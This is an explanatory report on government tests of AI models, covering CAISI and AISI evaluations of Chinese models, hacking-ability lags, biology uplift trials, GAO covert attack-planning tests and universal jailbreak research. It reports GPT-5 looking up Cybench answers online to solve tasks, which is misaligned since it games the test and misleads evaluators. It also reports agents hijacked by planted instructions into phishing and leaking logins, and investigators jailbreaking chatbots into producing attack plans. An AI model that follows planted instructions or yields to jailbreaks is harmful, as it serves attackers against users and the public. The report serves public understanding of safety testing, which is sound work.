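CAISI tested the DeepSeek models R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some of which it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance.

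According to NIST, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI published detailed scores in December 2025, when it added the model Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
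|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
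| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 led V3.1 by about 29 points on one hacking benchmark and 33 on the other, but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. Cheating may have added a little to the hacking lead. CAISI read through records of its tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer online, and none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases could have added at most 7.5 points.

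The choice of American model matters more. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table and lost only on hacking. Lutnick's verdict that "American AI dominates" is fair if the comparison is with GPT-5, but not if it is with the American model that a company could download in place of DeepSeek's. (In fairness to OpenAI, gpt-oss is a much smaller model.)

The cost result also depends on which models are compared. NIST reported that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that CAISI explained why it chose a smaller American model and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable,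 because a buyer who needs only that much ability will want the cheapest.

That finding didn't hold when CAISI (2026) evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. AISI found a far larger cost difference with a bigger American model. It estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

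### Hijacking, jailbreaks and propaganda

In CAISI's hijacking tests, an agent does an ordinary task with simulated tools, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out instructions testers planted. For its earlier experiment on Claude, CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo has settings for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

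In the DeepSeek evaluation's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Agents based on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models.

"Twelve times likelier" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company would treat those very differently. For one of the attacks, the theft of login codes, TechRepublic gives rates of 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American models. No sensible company would let an agent with a 37% rate read its email, and even a 4% rate should make it hesitate, because an attacker can send many emails.

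To measure resistance to jailbreaks, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique and counted how many each model answered. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American models to 8%. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%. The first range doesn't include NIST's 94%, perhaps because the two sources cover different groups of requests, but the gap is very large in both.

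A high response rate doesn't show how much the answers would help an attacker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later model from another Chinese company, describes a better measure. CAISI gave each model 30 malicious hacking requests, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model, and scored the answers for relevant detail as well as compliance. The jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. TechRepublic describes DeepSeek's answers as detailed, so its 94% response rate probably reflects substantive answers.

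To measure propaganda, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions (190, according to Daily Security Review), which they answered in their own words. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 scored each model by the average percentage of CCP talking points its answers agreed with. CAISI had expanded the question set by then, so it warns against comparing these scores with DeepSeek's from September.

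CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but censorship differs slightly from agreement with talking points. If a model refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, its answers would be heavily censored but would presumably agree with few talking points.

In the later evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, but with only 7% in English. It was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. These differences are evidence about intent, which model tests rarely provide. If Moonshot had wanted to spread propaganda abroad, the signs ought to be clearest in foreign languages. The pattern fits better with Moonshot obeying Chinese law at home, or with Chinese training text that repeats the government's positions. People who use the model in Chinese outside China would still get the slanted answers, but the result is weak evidence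 of the "malign foreign influence" that CAISI has been instructed to look for.

### Popularity as a risk

The tests of hijacking and jailbreaks would have made sense for a model from any country, but CAISI's treatment of DeepSeek's market share as a concern was newer. NIST lists adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lags, yet it also presents the growth in adoption as a concern, reporting that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

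Counting users makes sense in a security assessment, because a model that attackers can easily hijack is a more serious problem if ten thousand companies use it than if ten do. Downloads are a poor measure of users, however, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. DeepSeek's growth also started from a low base, since few people outside the field had heard of the company before R1.

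Market share is a problematic measure of security risk because it also measures commercial success, and CAISI's job includes helping American companies compete. A security agency should worry about a popular, insecure model whoever made it. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after release, had 10% as many downloads as R1 had at that age and under 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures suggest that gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads as R1, but in its summary NIST warns only about the spread of Chinese models.

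### Whether the tests were fair

A company that sells access to a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, but a downloaded model comes without those filters. Comparing a closed American model with its filters on to an unfiltered Chinese one could make Chinese developers look more careless than they are.

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explains that it tested the security of the American models as the public gets them, filters included, and of the Chinese models as they would be if a company ran them itself. It also warned that tests of the developers' own online services might give different results, especially on security. The results are useful to a company that plans to download a model and add nothing to it, but less useful to someone who uses DeepSeek's app or rents the model from a cloud provider that adds its own filters. Because the models were tested in different forms,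 the security gap between the two groups is also poor evidence of how well the Chinese developers trained their models. Separate figures for gpt-oss would have been a better guide, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

Lutnick said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous, a political conclusion that went well beyond the tests because CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models. The propaganda test covered only one government's narratives, so it could not show whether American models favour Washington's. Axios quotes a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

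Later results have not supported such a broad claim. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer against it than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of the malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. Being easy to hijack was evidently a fault of DeepSeek's models in 2025 rather than of Chinese models in general.

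GLM-5.2 did worse on other safeguards. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) without stating a malicious purpose. The mixed results for GLM-5.2 and the finding that V4 Pro was cheap suggest that CAISI's testing was fair, since officials set on making Chinese models look bad could have left out the favourable findings.

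### How CAISI calculates a lag in months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use pupils' answers to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the benchmark tasks as questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

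p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has an even chance of success. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in points, as in chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, and a lead of 200 points by about 3.

The numbers in this example are invented. An American model from January 2025 solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, so its odds of success are 1. A second American model, from January 2026, solves 10 out of 11, so its odds are 10 and it scores 400 points higher than the first. A Chinese model released in March 2026 solves three out of four, so its odds are 3 and it scores about 200 points higher than the January 2025 model. If American models improved steadily, they passed that level halfway through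 the year, in July 2025, so the Chinese model's lag is eight months.

CAISI's actual calculation uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gives equal weight to five subjects (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and fits trend lines to each country's leading models. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

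The 95% confidence interval for V4 Pro's score is plus or minus 28 points, a small margin relative to the pace of progress. If GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level, American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

The choice of benchmarks makes a much bigger difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's evaluation is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also included non-public tasks, which are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

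An average across five subjects can't show that a model is strong in one and weak in another. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one set of high-school mathematics problems, with 96% each, but solved only 32% of CAISI's hardest hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%. (CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the challenges.) The average may therefore be a poor guide for somebody worried about cyberattacks, who needs to know the lag in hacking.

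### Why the UK found a shorter lag

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only hacking. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI more simply runs an open-weight model on its hacking tests, finds the leading closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between their releases. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

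The two institutes' estimates differ mainly because they tested different models and subjects. CAISI's estimate of eight months was for V4 Pro across five subjects, while the UK's estimate of four to seven months was for GLM-5.2, which came out two months later and was better at hacking. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability and Opus 4.6 in hacking. Both institutes therefore put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking.

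AISI's and CAISI's results for V4 Pro are also closer than their headline figures. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even at release. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that test, which is outside AISI's published range and fairly consistent with CAISI's figure.

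The lag in months can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same. If American models improve by 60 points a month, a 480-point gap is a lag of eight months. At 120 points a month, it is a lag of four. Defenders care mostly about the lag, which AISI calls "preparation time", because it is how long they have before attackers can download a model with abilities that only closed models had before. A government that wants to know which country is ahead would care more about the gap in points.

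### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the model's files by 27 July. In the meantime, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

The institutes used two tests, ExploitBench and ten attempts at The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. A model earns credit for intermediate results, such as making the program crash in the right way. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

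| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not reported | Up to 7 of 10 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the headline is accurate. The Decoder suggests that the gap may be related to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), but the institutes did not design their tests to find the cause.

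The institutes' 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was wider than those for the other models. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall score on ExploitBench alone. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern a single piece of software, so even a precise score would not show how well the model attacks other software.

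The small samples also make these results uncertain. One complete attack in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so it is not clearly worse than the three in ten that Mythos Preview completed in April. No successes in 41 tasks is stronger evidence, but if the tasks were a random sample of such flaws, the true rate could still be almost 9%.

Small differences in scores also call for caution. Earlier in July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of error of less than one point, but the joint assessment gives it 24%. Differences in how testers set up a benchmark can evidently change a score by more than the stated error. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 looks reliable, and Kimi K3's progress on The Last Ones supports that lead.

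TechInformed points out that the steps in a range take different amounts of work, so reaching step 17 of 32 does not mean completing half of an attack. Comparing results across models is more useful. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind on that range, in the middle of the UK's estimate.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They again warned that The Last Ones, a simulated company network, is an easy target.

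### Once anyone can download the model

The finding that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" American models is less reassuring because the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests. The stronger American models may therefore refuse or report a criminal without special access, while the weaker Kimi K3 won't.

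When Moonshot published Kimi K3's files, it also gave up most of its means of responding to misuse, such as closing accounts or withdrawing the model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the files under a custom licence, but a licence does little to stop people who already intend to commit crimes. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals, which is why CAISI describes its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

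If testers find a weakness in a closed model, the developer can fix it for everybody, but the developer of an open-weight model can do that only before publishing the files. The institutes finished four days before Moonshot's deadline, but neither had the power to make a Chinese company wait. Once the files were published, the institutes' results were mainly useful to defenders.

Downloading a Chinese model also removes some risks. A company that runs it on its own computers does not have to send its data to China, so the House committee's complaint about the app does not apply. The remaining risk is mostly to other people, whom a malicious user may attack with the same model. AISI recognises that open-weight models have benefits for privacy, research and cost, and defenders use them too. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used them to fend off the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July.

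AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, before release, Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Reducing the ability makmore sense for an open-weight model than adding refusals, which users can remove.

The reduction seems to have been limited. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Moonshot had released the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out, so the lag has stayed about the same while the hacking ability that anyone can download has risen. Nobody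 outside Moonshot can tell how much hacking ability the company removed, or how easily further training would restore it, without a test of K3.1 Pro from before the reduction.

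## Tests of whether AI helps people build weapons or plan attacks

Testers can let a model carry out a whole cyberattack on a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. For biological weapons they have to use substitutes, because they can't let anyone build one to find out whether a model's advice was any good. Some testers give models exam questions. Others give beginners safer laboratory work that calls for similar skills, or pose as attackers and ask experts whether the resulting plan would work.

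The results seem to conflict. By 2025, the best models beat PhD scientists on biology questions. But in a large trial that summer, beginners with such models completed no more of the core laboratory work than beginners with only the internet. In November 2026, US investigators announced that four popular chatbots had each helped them plan an attack.

### Questions that experts find hard

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. For comparison, the institute also tested people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

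In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the human experts in biology. A model first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than they did. That increase is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model still got only about 61% of the marks.

The term "PhD-level expert" also needs careful interpretation. The institute counts four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, and someone with that background may never have had to work out why cells in a dish are dying. Even a working biologist will know much less about other branches of biology than about their own, whereas a model is trained on text about all of them. It is therefore easier for a model to beat the average expert over 280 questions than to beat the right specialist on one. A state weapons programme could hire that specialist, but a beginner working alone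 usually can't.

Troubleshooting questions, which ask how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong, come closer to what a beginner would need. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested could do so. The best scored about 83% on the biology questions. Models took longer to pass the experts on questions that include a photograph, such as one of a contaminated dish, but did so in mid-2025.

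The institute also asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders mark each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. Because AI graders can be wrong, the institute had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory, which confirmed that those protocols were feasible.

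AISI says a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. In 2025, models could find the pieces of a DNA design online but struggled to put them together in the right order.

The published results include no models released after October 2025. Models became far better at hacking over the following year. Progress in biology may have been slower, but scores this old are a poor guide to how current models would score.

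### Trials with a control group

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI. The control group, which works without it, can still use ordinary resources such as search engines, textbooks and videos. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or better informed than those who don't. Comparing the two groups also tests the objection that dangerous information is online anyway. If AI adds nothing to what people can already find, the control group will do just as well.

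AI has helped people a lot with tasks done at a desk. When AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed, because odds compare successes with failures rather than with all attempts. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply a success rate of about 34% for the AI group. If 50% had succeeded, it would imply about 82%.

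*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) presents a similar result for a range of computer-based tests. Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and a little over 17% for novices with it, or roughly three and a half times as high, which is a very large effect. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is also an odds ratio. On one long-form virology test, however, the AI group did no better than the control group.

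*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It is the largest public trial of its kind, though not a government study, and governments have few other results to rely on.

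The researchers set five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They told participants what to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials and equipment they needed. All the participants had four hours of training in using AI. After that, 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, while 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, filters that look for dangerous conversations, were off.

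The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

| Trial | Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Biology tests on a computer | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

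The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial, so a result that makes AI look harmless deserves some suspicion. But the design protects well against bias. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The team did lower the threshold for success on the virus task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

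### What the null result can rule out

This trial does not rule out that AI helps. Its main weakness is its statistical power, which is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on both the number of participants and how many of them succeed. If almost everyone fails in both groups, there are too few successes to compare.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, or about 14 people and 31 people. With around 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the work was far harder for novices than the researchers had expected, and only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the tasks.

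If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The planners had set up the trial to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of about 2.1. The result can't rule out a proportional increase of that size.

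The result can rule out a large increase in percentage points. Even at the top of the interval, only about 17% of the AI group would have finished, so it is very unlikely that these models could have enabled most beginners to do this work within eight weeks. This is less reassuring about a large population of beginners than about any one of them, because if AI doubles a small success rate, it also doubles the number of people who succeed.

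Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 stages of work that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached that stage. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

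The models' errors and the users' inexperience probably both limited how much AI helped. Models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and novices were unlikely to notice. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. By the end, participants with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

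AISI gives a more worrying account of its own unpublished laboratory studies. It says novices with AI can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and didn't find it. A link between use and success is weak evidence of uplift in any case, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. Without a success rate for a control group, it is hard to judge AISI's claim.

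The trial can't show how newer models would perform. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks, and later models such as GPT-5.5 have done far better in CAISI's tests of general ability. Better models should make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, which would remove one of the main obstacles in the trial. Better image analysis could also help with practical work, especially as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But reading more papers won't give anyone the manual skill that lab work requires. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

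### Investigators posing as attackers

Staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users with bad intentions. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes their tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, which GAO had identified as the four most used AI platforms. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the work, and GAO published the report on 18 November.

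With advice from experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They assigned two platforms at random to each scenario and didn't tell the developers. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. Within 12 hours, each platform had produced a plan with a method and specific targets, and three had also suggested when to attack. GAO didn't disclose the prompts, the details or which platform produced which plan.

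The office then checked whether the plans were viable by doing some of its own research, visiting sites and interviewing experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies one expert as a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. But the investigators validated only the parts they could check safely, so "viable" here means qualified people read the instructions and thought they would work.

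The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that site visits revealed misplaced roads in one plan and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited first would notice such errors, as the investigators did. Errors in bomb instructions are harder to spot and more dangerous to the person following them.

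GAO concluded that it could have caused "grave harm" if its staff had been malicious and had carried out the plans. Carrying them out would have required acquiring materials, building something that worked and not getting caught, and the investigators tested none of these steps.

The test is still good evidence about safeguards, because one success per platform is enough to show that a determined user could get past them. It can't show how often an attacker would succeed or which company's product is safest. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes a test that did measure a success rate, in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried gave help in more than half of their responses.

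GAO also claims that the platforms provided uplift. It accepts that the information wasn't new, but says they turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This may well be true, but all four tests used AI, so GAO did not measure how long the planning would take with only a search engine. The investigators may also have been more skilled than a typical attacker, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the user's experience.

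All four companies told the office that they had improved their products since the tests, and Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said they were still working on safety. According to Mascaro, Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful material by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings. It also disputed the comparison between models. One test each, on two different scenarios, isn't enough to rank them.

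According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, described the office's discussions with one company about more than 300 prompts that the investigators had submitted. In its defence, the company said that a third received benign answers, a third were refused and the rest were redirected towards something less harmful. Taken literally, that leaves no harmful answers, yet the investigators came away with an attack plan. Perhaps the fractions were rough and a few answers contained most of the plan. Or perhaps the investigators put it together from answers that each looked benign, in which case a filter that checks one answer at a time would not have caught them.

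### Hours of expert effort

GAO recorded whether its staff could defeat the safeguards, while AISI measures how hard it is to do so. AISI's experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different malicious requests, and record how long they take to find one. The answers must be about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so a method that produces only vague replies doesn't count.

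The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but finding one now takes longer for the best-defended systems. In tests of two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and more than seven hours to get the second to do so. A publicly known weakness was enough for the first model, but the expert had to invent a new attack for the second.

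The effort needed to break a system is a more useful measure than a success rate, because evaluators can compare it with the time and skill of a particular attacker. If every system eventually fails, testing whether anyone can break one always gives the same result. An attack that takes an expert seven hours might deter an impatient beginner, who the institute expects would need far longer, but it would hardly hinder a state.

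The 40-fold difference compares only two models on one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show a rate of progress. Jailbreaking was often much easier on other subjects and with other companies' models, and basic methods that anyone can find worked on some systems. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. When the institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Protection depended on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards.

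This uneven protection helps to explain GAO's results, because a company can have strong defences against requests about viruses and still let its model provide a plan for a bomb. GAO's investigators asked about explosives and the electrical grid, and they got past the safeguards with common techniques in the spring of 2026, well after some developers had made biological misuse much harder.

The hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak can also overstate how well a model is protected. If the expert publishes the jailbreak, others can use it within minutes until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The automated technique that the institute announced in February 2026 could reduce the effort needed to find one. Safeguards and developer fixes of this kind do not protect an open-weight model.

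### Why the methods disagree

Exam results and laboratory results differ mostly because laboratory work requires skill as well as knowledge. A model might be able to explain why a cell culture has failed when the person holding the dish can't describe what they see. Experts write the exam questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know which facts are relevant, what to ask next or when the answer is wrong. They also suggest that their own trial could err in the opposite direction from the exams, by underestimating what novices with more practice at using AI could do.

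The same difference matters when comparing a virus with a bomb or an attack on a substation. Much of what GAO obtained was planning, such as choosing a target and a time, which a chatbot can do almost entirely in text. Producing a virus takes weeks of delicate manual work, and text helps less with that. The few known cases fit this pattern, though they are only anecdotes. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, while users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's model.

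Trials with novices also provide little evidence about trained groups, and it isn't obvious whether AI would help those groups more or less. It might help a team of biologists less because they already know much of what a model could tell them, or more because they can catch its mistakes, ask better questions and put the answers into practice. For a threat assessment, this is probably the most important gap in the public evidence, because people with training are much closer to being able to cause mass casualties. A trial with experts would be difficult to run because they are expensive and a task hard enough to challenge them may be too dangerous to set.

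None of these methods tests whether a plotter can buy supplies and keep the project secret, which are stages where many plots might fail with or without AI. The laboratory trial supplied the materials and equipment, and it didn't require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. GAO's platforms gave advice on how to avoid police attention, but nobody tried to follow it. Faster planning could still matter, because it would give the police less time to notice a plot and the plotter less time to have second thoughts.

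If information is already public, that is a good reason not to worry much about a chatbot that only repeats it, but a weaker one when a system selects the information, fits it to a particular place and answers follow-up questions. The desk-based trials support this, since their control groups had the internet and still did much worse than the participants using AI. In the laboratory, the advantage was too small for a trial of 153 people to detect reliably.

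Government scientists can in principle go further in secret, for instance by comparing a model's answers with real weapons designs. A national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 assigned such work on nuclear and radiological risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear warheads. Anthropic said in 2025 that the agency had been assessing its models, and that together they had built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones about topics like power stations and medicine. Less is public about chemical and biological weapons. CAISI's instructions list both as subjects but include no methods or results.

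## Classified US testing of models' hacking ability

The US government also tests models' hacking ability in secret. Until mid-2026, CAISI, part of a standards agency, did most of the publicly known testing and published some of its results. An executive order in June gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's classified systems. By December the NSA was reportedly slowing the release of some American models, and the public could see neither its tests nor its results.

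### TRAINS and the testing agreements

The NSA had taken part in AI testing for some time, though not as the lead agency. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had more than ten member agencies.

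The taskforce's members were to jointly develop tests and run red-teaming exercises on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. The institute chaired the taskforce, so intelligence staff contributed expertise to a civilian-run project.

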